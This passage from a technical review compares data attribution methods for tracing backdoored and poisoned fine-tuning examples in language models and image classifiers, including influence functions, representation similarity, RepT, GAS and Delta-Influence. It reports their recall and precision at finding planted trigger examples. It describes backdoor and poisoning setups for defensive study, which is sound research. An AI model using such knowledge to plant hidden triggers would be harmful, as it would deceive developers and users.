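Adding triggers changed the task as well as making it harder. In the five-trigger dataset, five of every six training examples were planted, and a method got no credit for flagging one with the wrong trigger. The low recall therefore shows that the estimators couldn't tell one trigger's examples from another's, but not that they confused planted examples with clean ones, which is the mistake that matters most to someone cleaning a dataset. The same paper's test with varying shares of harmful data is closer to cleaning a dataset, and the gradient-based methods did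 badly there too when the share was small.

The estimators were somewhat better at ranking a correct example first. With five triggers on Llama-2, Grad-Dot's top-ranked example had the right trigger for 42.6% of queries, against 17% by chance, and DataInf's did for 26%. On Mistral, DataInf's did for 16.3%, no better than chance.

### Three proposed causes

Li and colleagues blame three things: errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence, and a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour.

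They argue that LoRA fine-tuning gives a low-rank Hessian, so the loss curves in only a few directions. Once a constant λ is added to the diagonal, they say, the inverse Hessian is close to 1/λ times the identity matrix, which doesn't affect the ranking. Influence functions would then reduce to Grad-Dot. LiSSA's results support this, since its recall was within 0.1 percentage points of Grad-Dot's in five of the six columns.

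But low rank isn't enough for the argument to work. In a direction with curvature σ, the correct factor is 1/(σ + λ), which is close to 1/λ only if σ is much smaller than λ. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.91 rather than 10. This error matters a lot because training gradients tend to lie in the few curved directions.

A simpler explanation for LiSSA's results is that Li and colleagues ran it for only ten steps. LiSSA converges only if the step size is less than one divided by the largest curvature, so stopping after ten steps in effect adds at least a tenth of the largest curvature to the Hessian's diagonal. LiSSA then treats all the much flatter directions nearly alike, as Grad-Dot does. DataInf's recall was also 14 points higher than Grad-Dot's with three triggers on Llama-2, which would be surprising if the Hessian made no difference.

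Hong and colleagues tested the effect of better Hessian approximations, using networks small enough to calculate the exact Hessian and about 5,000 retrainings per setting. Closer approximations produced scores that better predicted the results of retraining. Wang and colleagues found the same on larger networks, using a method that refines EK-FAC's estimate with a few hundred LiSSA-like steps. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the linear datamodeling score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with the improved inverse and averaging over several models.

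So errors in the inverse matter, at least for predicting retraining. They may partly explain EK-FAC's poor result in Tailor and colleagues' backdoor test, which used the same kind of network and photographs. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers, and Wang and colleagues saw an especially large improvement there. But a good datamodeling score doesn't guarantee good recall of planted examples, and Karthikeyan and Søgaard's exact inverse failed on the letters.

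The second proposed cause is that fine-tuning may not have converged, although the derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss is at a minimum. Li and colleagues saved checkpoints during training and measured each method's accuracy at every one. Representation similarity did well throughout, while DataInf and Grad-Dot had low accuracy that fluctuated in similar ways. Their accuracy didn't improve steadily as the loss levelled off, as it should have if stopping training too soon were the only problem.

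Hong and colleagues' experiments on small networks provide better evidence for this cause. Their influence scores predicted the results of retraining better after 100 passes over the data than after ten. The choice of approximation also mattered more early in training. After ten passes, ignoring the network's own curvature accounted for 72% of the total loss in score between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction. This share fell to 5% after 1,000 passes. TracIn's success on the letters, where influence functions failed, would also be expected if convergence were a problem, since TracIn doesn't assume it. However, Grad-Cos also succeeded, and it uses only the final model.

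Li and colleagues consider the third cause the most fundamental. They measured how far fine-tuning moved Llama-2's parameters and how much it changed the share of harmful requests that the model answered:

| Models compared | Change in harmful answers (percentage points) | Distance between parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original and harmless fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Original and harmful fine-tuning | 90.71 | 0.13 |
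| Harmful and mixed fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Harmless and harmful data moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful data changed the behaviour, so distance is a poor guide to behaviour. The table is not evidence against the influence function, however, because the function multiplies the movement by the query gradient and so also depends on direction. If the query gradient is (1, 0), a movement of (0.13, 0) changes the query's loss by 0.13, while a movement of (0, 0.13) doesn't change it.

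A stronger, related objection is that the query's loss may not capture the behaviour of interest. In the examples Li and colleagues print, the answers to the same request under different triggers differ mainly in their first few words, so a loss averaged over a long answer mostly reflects the harmful content the answers share. This could explain why the estimators had trouble telling the triggers apart. It also fits the finding in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that gradient-based methods did better when the query measured only the planted part of the response. A query limited to the first few words would test this explanation.

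### Do better methods change the result?

Li and colleagues' results are limited evidence against influence functions. They tested three low-compute estimators, but not EK-FAC, on a few hundred to 1,800 examples, in models with only a small fraction of their parameters trainable. Wang and colleagues note that LiSSA has done badly in several public comparisons, sometimes worse than Grad-Dot, even though in principle it should be more accurate than EK-FAC. They attribute this to difficult tuning and slow convergence. Their improved method also did well on GPT-2, but they measured its agreement with retraining, using 1,000 fine-tuned models, rather than its recovery of planted examples.

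Some results on larger language models are also favourable. *RRInf* (Tu, Chen and Du, 2025) reports that its influence estimate beat existing methods at detecting noisy data and identifying influential data, on models including Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) treats gradient-based methods as the state of the art for instruction-tuned models. Its method, which learns representations for attribution, only matches their performance, though with nearly 100 times less computation. Neither paper's result is about backdoors, so these results are a reason not to dismiss influence functions in general, but they don't cast doubt on the low recall.

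*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (2025) deals with poisoned fine-tuning data and doesn't require knowing the trigger. When the method used influence scores with a single transformation of the text, only 3.5% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Combining several kinds of transformation raised that share, the precision, to between 66% and 100%. The F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was between 79.5% and 95.2%. These results suggest that the influence scores contained a usable signal, but separating it from the noise took a good deal of extra processing.

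Other tests are less encouraging, even with better approximations. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues found that EK-FAC couldn't reliably trace a single poisoned test example back to the poisoned training data. Tailor and colleagues' result for EK-FAC is consistent with this.

Kreer and colleagues think the inverse Hessian is the wrong thing to calculate. A large network's loss has no curvature in some directions, so its Hessian has no true inverse to approximate. They avoid needing the inverse by averaging over many parameter settings close to the trained model. In their 2026 conference slides, they give the method's limits as about three billion parameters and 50 million tokens of text, which is enough for many fine-tuning sets but far too little for a pretraining corpus.

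The gradient-based methods that worked best on planted data changed the scoring rather than just inverting the Hessian more accurately. InfoLoss replaced the loss with uncertainty about the output. Yu and colleagues changed how several gradient-based methods calculate their scores, which brought those methods close to perfect recall on invented facts. The standard scoring is therefore a more likely cause of the failures than gradients in general. Someone could measure how much the inverse Hessian contributes by planting a backdoor in a language model, fine-tuning all of its parameters, and comparing the recall of Grad-Dot, EK-FAC and Wang and colleagues' more accurate method on the same queries.

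## Why does comparing internal representations find nearly all of them?

Representation similarity ranks training examples by how close their internal activations are to the query's. It found about 89% or more of the planted examples in both Tailor and colleagues' photographs and Li and colleagues' multi-trigger language models, probably because a planted example has the same trigger as the query. Once a model has learned the backdoor, its response to the trigger makes up a large part of its activations for both the example and the query.

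Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, similarly explains that a trigger dominates a model's activations more directly than it dominates the gradients. Representation similarity also beat every gradient-based method in Nautiyal's backdoor test, but Nautiyal did not report the scores because the run had failed one of its checks.

### How the comparison works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. In Llama-2-7B the list has 4,096 numbers. The usual form of representation similarity works like this:

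1. Run the trained model on a training example, prompt and response together, and keep the last layer's hidden state for the last token. A token's hidden state can draw on every token before it, so this one can reflect the whole example.
2. Do the same for the query.
3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a and b: cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
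4. Repeat this for every training example and rank the examples by their cosines.

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, for cooking, sport and the trigger. A query about cooking with the trigger might be (1, 0, 3), and a planted example about sport (0, 1, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.9. A clean example about cooking, (1, 0, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the query, so the planted example ranks higher even though its subject is different. If the model reacted weakly to the trigger, so that the third number was 0.5 instead of 3, the planted example would score 0.2 and the clean example 0.89, and the clean example would rank higher.

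This may explain why the method finds fewer planted examples when they have no trigger in common, since harmful requests about different subjects need not have similar internal representations. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues also mixed 20 harmful examples without a trigger into 230 harmless ones. The top-ranked example was harmful for at least 96% of queries, but recall was 51% on Llama-2 and 16% on Mistral, compared with 8% by chance.

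Comparing representations also takes relatively little compute because it needs no gradients. When Jiao and colleagues used it to choose fine-tuning data, it took about four hours on one GPU, while comparing gradients took about nine.

However, comparing representations doesn't estimate what would happen if the training data changed. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, point out that it rests on the assumption that an example close to the query is influential. They compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models, using one method's scores to predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. When one method used activations and the other used gradients, the average accuracy was at most 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Representation similarity is therefore not a way to estimate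 influence scores with less compute.

### RepT

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* adds a gradient to the comparison, in a method called RepT (representation gradient tracing). It has five steps:

1. Choose a layer. Run the model on a small set of examples from the task and measure how similar each layer's hidden states are to those of the layer before. Use the layer where this similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no single lowest point.
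2. Take the hidden state of the last prompt token at that layer, H. This is the model's summary of the prompt just before it responds.
3. Take the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state of the first response token, g. It has one slope for each number in the hidden state, rather than one for each parameter, and shows how the hidden state would have to change to make the response more likely.
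4. Join H and g into a single list, called the signature. For Llama-2-7B it has 8,192 numbers.
5. Rank the training examples by the cosine between their signatures and the query's.

The researchers compared RepT with six gradient-based methods, including LESS, RapidIn, LoGra and two versions of TracIn. LESS compares the directions of compressed gradients, after adjusting the training gradients to reflect how the optimiser would use them. RapidIn shuffles and compresses the gradients, and LoGra uses influence functions with gradients compressed layer by layer.

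The backdoor test had 250 planted examples among 5,000, so a random ranking would have a precision of 5%. The table gives precision at 10, followed by precision at 250, which equals recall:

| Backdoor test (%) | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.3 / 5.8 | 2.3 / 4.8 | 0.7 / 4.2 |
| DataInf | 1.8 / 6.0 | 3.0 / 6.4 | 0.7 / 4.6 |
| TracIn | 3.8 / 6.2 | 6.0 / 6.5 | 2.5 / 5.0 |
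| TracIn, normalised gradients | 12.4 / 6.8 | 15.6 / 6.6 | 4.9 / 4.9 |
| RapidIn | 4.8 / 5.2 | 5.2 / 5.3 | 4.5 / 5.1 |
| LESS | 12.1 / 7.2 | 24.2 / 7.7 | 5.6 / 4.9 |
| LoGra | 3.5 / 4.5 | 8.3 / 5.4 | 3.5 / 4.7 |
| RepT | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 99.7 | 100 / 99.9 |

RepT missed less than one of the 250 planted examples on average. None of the other methods found more than 8% of them.

The gradient-based methods did better in a second test, which had 250 harmful examples without a trigger among 4,750 ordinary ones:

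| Harmful-data test (%) | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.1 / 10.0 | 3.5 / 10.7 | 1.6 / 23.1 |
| DataInf | 0.0 / 2.8 | 0.4 / 5.7 | 3.7 / 11.7 |
| TracIn | 3.5 / 13.2 | 33.9 / 21.0 | 18.6 / 16.8 |
| TracIn, normalised gradients | 63.5 / 18.8 | 86.9 / 24.2 | 92.2 / 22.8 |
| RapidIn | 1.8 / 5.3 | 1.8 / 5.6 | 4.6 / 5.8 |
| LESS | 90.4 / 24.0 | 97.8 / 29.2 | 95.9 / 24.3 |
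| LoGra | 20.6 / 11.0 | 36.3 / 12.3 | 17.9 / 5.7 |
| RepT | 99.6 / 98.8 | 99.3 / 96.6 | 100 / 99.2 |

On average, at least nine of LESS's top ten samples were harmful, but it found only 60 to 73 of the 250. The researchers attribute its lead over the other gradient-based methods to how it handles gradient length. Short responses have longer gradients, so a dot product favours them regardless of content. LESS avoids this by using cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length.

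The researchers attribute LESS's much worse performance on the backdoor to the close similarity between planted and clean examples, whereas a harmful example differs from an ordinary one in its subject and most of its response. Gradient length doesn't explain the worse performance.

RepT's results don't depend on LoRA or on the size of the model. On harmful data, its precision at 100 was 99.8% when the researchers fine-tuned all of Llama-2-7B's parameters, and 98.5% on the 70-billion-parameter version. LESS's precision was 28% and 38%, respectively.

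### Why gradients dilute the trigger

Parameter gradients contain the same activations that representation similarity uses. For a single token in a single linear layer, the gradient is the matrix g aᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is

(a · a′)(g · g′)

The dot product of two tokens' gradient matrices equals the dot product of their activations multiplied by the dot product of their slopes. An example's gradient is the sum of these matrices over its tokens, so the dot product of two examples' gradients has a term for every pair of tokens, one from each example. Two 100-token texts have 10,000 pairs, and few of them involve the planted part. As in the test on photographs, the slopes also shrink once the model has learned the backdoor.

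Representation similarity avoids both problems. It compares representations at one position in each text, where the model has already combined information from all the earlier tokens, and it doesn't use the model's errors. That helps it find planted examples, but leaving out the errors also leaves out part of what the model learned from each example.

Li and colleagues make this precise in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. Suppose that a model's activations φ(x) are fixed and its output is the weighted sum w · φ(x). A training step that raises the output for a training input x changes w to w + ηφ(x), where η is the step size. The output for the query q then rises by

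η φ(q) · φ(x)

Apart from the step size, this is the similarity between the two sets of activations. But the formula assumes that training on x always raises the output, whatever the correct answer for x is. The similarity therefore measures how strongly training on x would affect the output on the query, but not whether it would raise or lower it.

They also looked for mislabelled photographs in CIFAR-10, where the image is normal and only the label is wrong. With 20% of the labels wrong, representation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.216, barely better than the 0.198 of a random ranking. LiSSA scored between 0.42 and 0.59, depending on how they measured the behaviour. An image classifier's activations don't include the label, so representation similarity had almost no information about which labels were wrong. A language model's activations can reflect the response, because the response is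 part of the text the model processes.

### Examples with the trigger and a normal response

The backdoor dataset could also include an example that has the trigger but a normal, polite response. Training on it would weaken the backdoor, if it had any effect. But if its prompt were the same as a planted example's, the hidden state of the last prompt token would be the same, because the model hasn't reached the response yet, so a method that compared only prompts would rank the two examples equally.

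RepT addresses this by including in its signature a gradient that depends on the response. Some evidence suggests that the gradient matters. On harmful data, the full signature did better than either half alone. For one wrong answer about silver, RepT's token-level scores, which use only the gradients, were highest at the planted wrong word in the training text.

How much the gradient helps depends on its length relative to the hidden state's, because RepT adds the two comparisons rather than multiplying them. The dot product of two signatures is H · H′ + g · g′. Suppose two examples have identical hidden states and perpendicular gradients. If the hidden states and gradients all have the same length, the cosine between the signatures is 0.5. If the hidden states are ten times as long as the gradients, the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, so the difference between the responses barely affects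 it. RepT's formula doesn't rescale either half, and the gradients could well be short for responses the model has learned.

The backdoor test can't show how much the gradient contributes, because the planted examples resemble each other in both halves. The two examples the researchers print share a prefix in the prompt and an insult in the response. A text search for the insult might have found most of the planted examples. The researchers didn't include a text search or ordinary representation similarity in the comparison, and they tested the halves separately only on harmful data.

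The conditional backdoor in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* comes close to the thought experiment. It included harmless examples that had the trigger in other contexts, with the correct answer:

| Method | AUPRC | Harmless trigger examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.105 | 10.2% |
| Representation similarity | 0.492 | 21.2% |
| TracIn, query loss over the whole response | 0.481 | 2.9% |
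| TracIn, query score for the answer only | 0.872 | 0.1% |

Representation similarity found many of the planted examples, but it also flagged twice as many harmless trigger examples as a random ranking, which is the mistake the thought experiment predicts. TracIn had almost the same AUPRC when the query covered the whole response, but it made different mistakes, flagging far fewer harmless trigger examples. The AUPRC of representation similarity also varied a lot between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

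Gradient-based methods other than TracIn had AUPRCs of at most 0.22. TracIn may have done better because it also uses checkpoints from before the model had learned the planted answers. The comparison didn't include RepT, so it is unknown whether RepT's gradient would have been enough to exclude the harmless examples.

### Safe refusals as distractors

Jiao and colleagues tested a similar weakness with harmful requests instead of triggers. They took unsafe examples from three collections and mixed 97, 66 or 70 of them into 10,000 harmless conversations. In a second version, they also added 66, 121 or 100 safe refusals to similar requests. Developers often train models on such refusals to make them safer, so a method that removes the refusals along with the unsafe examples could do harm.

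These are the AUPRCs, averaged over the three collections, without and then with the refusals. A random ranking would score about 0.01.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.672 → 0.498 | 0.759 → 0.597 | 0.989 → 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.704 → 0.515 | 0.695 → 0.481 | 0.627 → 0.372 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.584 → 0.466 | 0.686 → 0.510 | 0.567 → 0.442 |
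| Grad-Dot | 0.522 → 0.326 | 0.550 → 0.302 | 0.371 → 0.234 |
| DataInf | 0.563 → 0.328 | 0.552 → 0.304 | not run |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 → 0.313 | 0.609 → 0.334 | not run |

Representation similarity was almost perfect on the largest model, but its score fell by two fifths when the refusals were added. About a hundred of these distractors among 10,000 conversations were enough because they resembled the queries much more closely than the other conversations did.

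A method that ranked all the unsafe examples and refusals above everything else, but couldn't tell the two apart, would have an AUPRC of about 0.60, 0.35 and 0.41 on the three collections. Representation similarity on the largest model had 0.60, 0.64 and 0.51, so it distinguished unsafe responses from refusals fairly well on the second collection, slightly on the third and hardly at all on the first.

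The performance of the gradient-based methods also dropped a lot, although in principle they should have had an advantage, because an unsafe answer and a refusal to the same request should push the model in opposite directions. Much of the gradient reflects the request and the style of the conversation, which the two examples share.

The refusals barely affected safety classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful text. WildGuard's AUPRC fell from 0.827 to 0.817, and Llama Guard 3's from 0.782 to 0.766. Weaker classifiers scored between 0.25 and 0.55 in both versions. On the two small models, WildGuard beat every attribution method even without refusals. These classifiers use only the text of the training examples, not the model trained on them, so they can do well only when the planted text is recognisably harmful. Nothing in a harmless-looking backdoor example would lead them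 to flag it.

### Are the most similar examples the ones that matter?

In a typical planted test, the examples that contain the trigger also cause the behaviour, so a method that detects either property will find the same examples. Retraining can separate the two properties because it shows whether the similar examples change the model.

Some of this evidence favours similarity. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on only the training examples that each method ranked highest. On tasks about emotions and grammar, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models than those chosen by influence functions. On arithmetic, all the methods did about equally well. Similar examples can therefore help teach a behaviour, as one would expect if training on one input mostly affects inputs with similar activations.

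Jiao and colleagues' retraining results point the other way. Using the data without refusals, they removed the 30 training examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the eight-billion-parameter model. These are the shares of its responses that got the most harmful rating:

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the unsafe examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
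| Without representation similarity's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| No unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

Representation similarity's AUPRC was at least 0.98 on all three collections, so almost all of the 30 examples it removed must have been unsafe. LESS had AUPRCs of only 0.50 to 0.77, but the model was safer after its choices were removed. Perhaps LESS found the unsafe examples with the most effect. It may also have removed ordinary-looking conversations that made the model less safe. Gradients can reveal differences of that kind. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found in *Follow the Gradient* that insecure code had gradients closer to a misaligned model's harmful outputs than closely matched secure code did in 60% of random pairs for one model and 87% for another.

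But the retraining results are too noisy to show that LESS chose better. Removing the examples that representation similarity chose apparently raised the share of harmful responses on JailbreakBench from 60% to 74%, although nearly all of those examples were unsafe. Removing the examples that LESS chose made the model safer on ToxicChat than a model trained on no unsafe examples. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five sets of responses from each retrained model, which doesn't remove random differences between training runs.

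## Can influence scores be corrected so that planted examples stand out?

Correcting influence scores can make planted examples stand out in classifiers. In most tests with a trigger, corrected scores found more than 90% of the planted examples, although some methods also flagged many clean ones. There is much less evidence for language models that generate text. Corrections are still worth pursuing because an influence score, unlike representation similarity, can show whether an example made the query's output more or less likely.

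### Dividing by gradient length

Well-learned examples get low influence scores because their gradients are small. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. In a two-label classifier, the slope of the loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label, so an example with p = 0.6 gets 400 times the weight of one with p = 0.999.

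This penalty is largest for planted examples, because models tend to learn them quickly and confidently. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed this by adding 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained with the zeros always classified new zeros as airplanes, while networks trained without them classified new zeros almost at random, so the planted zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of four standard estimators, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential images. The loss on the zeros was usually several orders of magnitude smaller than the loss on the photographs.

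One correction, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), a planted example's is (0.1, 0) and a clean example's is (3, 4). Their dot products with the query are 0.1 and 3, so the clean example ranks higher. Dividing by length changes the two training gradients to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The scores become 1 and 0.6, so the planted example now ranks first.

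Applied to TracIn, the correction gives a method called GAS (gradient aggregated similarity):

GAS(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(∇L(q, θₜ), ∇L(z, θₜ))

With only the final checkpoint, GAS ranks examples exactly as Grad-Cos does. With several checkpoints, dividing the query's gradient by its length also affects the ranking. The query's gradient is long early in training because the model has not yet learned the planted answer, and without the division those early checkpoints could dominate the sum.

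A variant, GAS-L, divides each layer's gradient by its own length. In one small image network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the query's gradient, which could hide useful signals in the other layers.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the methods on three kinds of data. In the speech test, a burst of noise made a network misclassify spoken digits. The image test had 150 planted images among 10,000, with three different triggers. The text test had 50 planted film reviews among more than 67,000. These had no trigger and changed a classifier's answer for one particular review. The table gives the AUPRC, averaged over the different versions of each test:

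| Test | Random ranking | Influence function | TracIn | GAS | GAS-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Images | 0.015 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Film reviews | 0.0007 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

The improvement was largest on the film reviews. The influence function ranked the 50 planted reviews only slightly better than chance, while GAS-L ranked them almost perfectly.

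The researchers also removed the highest-scoring examples in rounds, retraining each time, until the model no longer gave the planted answer to the query. With GAS-L, this removed 92% of the planted images and 0.73% of the clean ones. That was 138 planted images and about 70 clean ones, so about two thirds of the removed images were planted. In a fourth test, with 50 planted clean-label images among 25,000, GAS-L removed only 59% of the planted images before the answer changed.

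Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their approach to work less well when there are very few planted examples, or so many (say 10% of the data) that high scores are no longer unusual. Planted examples designed to get low GAS scores were only slightly harder to identify, with the AUPRC in one test falling from 0.73 to 0.68.

Results on language models are much worse. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, TracIn with normalised gradients found less than 7% of the planted examples in the backdoor test, where chance was 5%. Dividing a gradient by its length doesn't change its direction, so it can't help when the other tokens of a response contribute much more to the gradient than the planted part.

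### Altering the query

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, keep the ordinary influence score but calculate it several times, altering the query each time. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the work in 2026 as *Delta-Influence*. The method starts with a query, which is an image with its planted label, and works like this:

1. Replace the label with a random one, and apply a random edit to the image, such as blurring it, rotating it or changing its colours. Call this alteration gⱼ.
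2. Use EK-FAC to estimate each training example's influence on the altered query, and subtract its influence on the original: Δ(i, j) = I(zᵢ, gⱼ(q)) − I(zᵢ, q).
3. Repeat this for n different alterations.
4. Flag example i if Δ(i, j) is below a threshold τ for at least n − t of the alterations, where t is the number of exceptions allowed.

Positive influence here means that the example supports the query's label. (The paper's influence formula has a minus sign that would reverse this, but in its results positive values indicate support.) If a planted example's influence is 8 on the original query and −3 on an altered one, Δ is −3 − 8 = −11.

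Planted scores collapse mainly because of the new label. Training on a planted example teaches the network to answer "dog" when the trigger is present, which lowers the query's loss if its label is "dog" and raises it for any other label. The new label also makes the query's gradient much larger. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 99%, the slope of the loss for that output has a magnitude of 0.01 when the label is "dog" and 0.99 when it is "ship". Most of the change in influence may therefore come from the altered query.

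Clean images of dogs can also count against the new label, so some of their scores fall too. Voting excludes many of them because the image edits change clean scores less predictably. Suppose each clean image's score had a 50% chance of falling below the threshold under each edit, independently of the other edits. If the vote flagged images whose scores fell below the threshold for at least nine of ten edits, it would flag only 1.1% of clean images. In a dataset of 50,000 images with 500 planted, that would still be about 530 clean images, more than the number planted.

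Li and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The three attacks used a small patch as a trigger, a faint pattern covering the whole image as a trigger, and clean-label poisoning aimed at one test image. Each attack planted 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 125 in CIFAR-100, except that the patch needed 350 in CIFAR-100 to work.

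They compared Delta-Influence with uncorrected EK-FAC and TRAK, and with two methods that look for unusual activations without using a query. Activation clustering groups the last-layer activations within each class and flags the smaller group. The spectral signatures method flags images whose activations stand out along the direction in which their class varies most. The table gives recall, followed by precision:

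| Test (%) | Chance precision | EK-FAC | TRAK | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 67.1 / 2.8 | 93.6 / 1.9 | 94.9 / 2.2 | 88.3 / 3.6 | 99.1 / 17.6 |
| Patch, CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 70.0 / 3.2 | 100 / 1.4 | 96.3 / 1.6 | 82.6 / 1.3 | 96.9 / 37.3 |
| Faint pattern, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 100 / 2.9 | 70.6 / 1.4 | 99.1 / 2.2 | 88.3 / 1.3 | 100 / 13.3 |
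| Faint pattern, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 96.8 / 0.9 | 96.8 / 0.5 | 100 / 0.6 | 78.4 / 0.5 | 100 / 2.9 |
| Clean-label, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 17.4 / 0.8 | 49.8 / 1.0 | 93.4 / 2.1 | 96.8 / 1.4 | 19.4 / 3.3 |
| Clean-label, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 47.2 / 0.4 | 48.0 / 0.2 | 55.2 / 0.3 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 62.4 / 2.1 |

Delta-Influence found almost all the planted images in the four tests with a trigger, and its precision was three to twelve times that of EK-FAC. But most of the images it flagged were clean. It flagged about 2,800 images to find nearly all 500 with the patch in CIFAR-10, and about 4,300 to find the 125 with the faint pattern in CIFAR-100.

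The other methods had high recall mainly because they flagged even more images. TRAK found every patched image in CIFAR-100 by flagging about 25,000 images, half the dataset. EK-FAC flagged about 12,000 images to reach its 67% recall in the first row. It found 6% in Tailor and colleagues' test, which counted only the 50 top-ranked images.

Delta-Influence found far fewer of the clean-label images, though retraining suggests that only some of these images caused the misclassification. A detector that looks for artificial frequency patterns did better on the clean-label images in CIFAR-10, with 94% recall and 10% precision, but it found only 2% to 3% of the images with the faint pattern.

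Li and colleagues also tested label changes and image edits separately. For the patch in CIFAR-10, changing only the label gave 97.5% recall but 4% precision, while editing only the image gave 69% recall and 14% precision. So the label change finds the planted images, and the image edits help exclude clean ones.

Voting may account for much of the method's advantage over EK-FAC. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the researchers planted a patch in about a tenth of the images. With one query, Delta-Influence had 100% recall and 49% precision. EK-FAC nearly matched this, with 97% recall and 49% precision, by voting over ten different unaltered queries. The alterations are therefore most useful when a developer has only one query. With five queries, Delta-Influence's precision rose to 67%.

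### Inverting the query's meaning

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* also compares influence before and after altering the query, but it looks for scores that stay strong. The method inverts the query's meaning, for example by putting "Not:" in front of it. In the paper's main test, T5-small, a small language model, classified text by sentiment. The planted examples contained a trigger phrase and were labeled "positive" regardless of their content.

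A clean positive example should support the answer "positive" for a favourable query and oppose it once the query is negated. A planted example trained the model to respond to the trigger, which is still in the negated query, so the planted example's influence should hardly change.

The two methods identify planted examples by opposite patterns because they alter different parts of the query. Delta-Influence changes the label that the trigger leads to, so the scores of planted examples collapse. Inverting the meaning changes the surrounding text and keeps the trigger, so the scores of clean examples reverse while those of planted examples stay strong. This difference could explain Delta-Influence's lower recall with image edits alone, since a patch can survive an edit, which would keep some planted examples' scores high.

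With a single transformation, only 23 of the 653 examples the method flagged were planted, which is not much better than chance in data that was about 2% planted. The full fine-tuning set contained 1,000 planted examples, so if the search covered all of it, recall was 2.3%.

The researcher then combined six transformations of three kinds, which changed individual words, phrasing or grammar, and tested them on 1,000 examples, 33 of them planted. Flagging the examples whose scores varied most between transformations found all 33, with 66% precision. Flagging only examples that ranked near the top under several kinds of transformation found 91% of the planted examples, with no false positives.

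Flagging the most variable scores doesn't fit the original idea, which was to flag scores that stay the same. Flagging variable scores may work because planted examples have strong influence, so even a modest relative change in their scores is large in absolute terms. If so, the test is better evidence that planted examples are unusually influential than that inversion leaves their influence unchanged.

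The other tests were less successful. In one, the researcher fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 school maths problems, 1% of which were planted. With a single transformation, six of the ten top-ranked examples were planted, but the top 100 included only 15 planted examples, about a fifth of all those in the data. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the combined method needed too much memory. Plain influence scores found every planted example there, but only by flagging about 85% of the data. Their precision was 5.9%, barely above the 5% of the data that was planted.

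### Clustering and unlearning

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, avoid scoring examples individually, because planted examples are redundant. Their method discards groups of innocent examples until only the planted group is left:

1. Represent each training example by a gradient that estimates how unlearning it would change the network's last layer.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
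3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the network to give every label equal probability on that cluster, while still fitting the rest of the training data. This imitates a network that never learned from the cluster.
4. Measure the copy's loss on the query with its planted label. If it is no higher than the original network's loss, the cluster is innocent, so discard it.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when neither cluster is innocent.

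For a patch trigger in CIFAR-10, the original network's average loss on the query was 0.09. Unlearning a clean cluster lowered it to 0.02, and unlearning a planted cluster raised it to 6.91. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 91%, 98% and 0.1% for the planted label, so the clusters were easy to tell apart. The search averaged about three rounds and took 11 minutes on one GPU.

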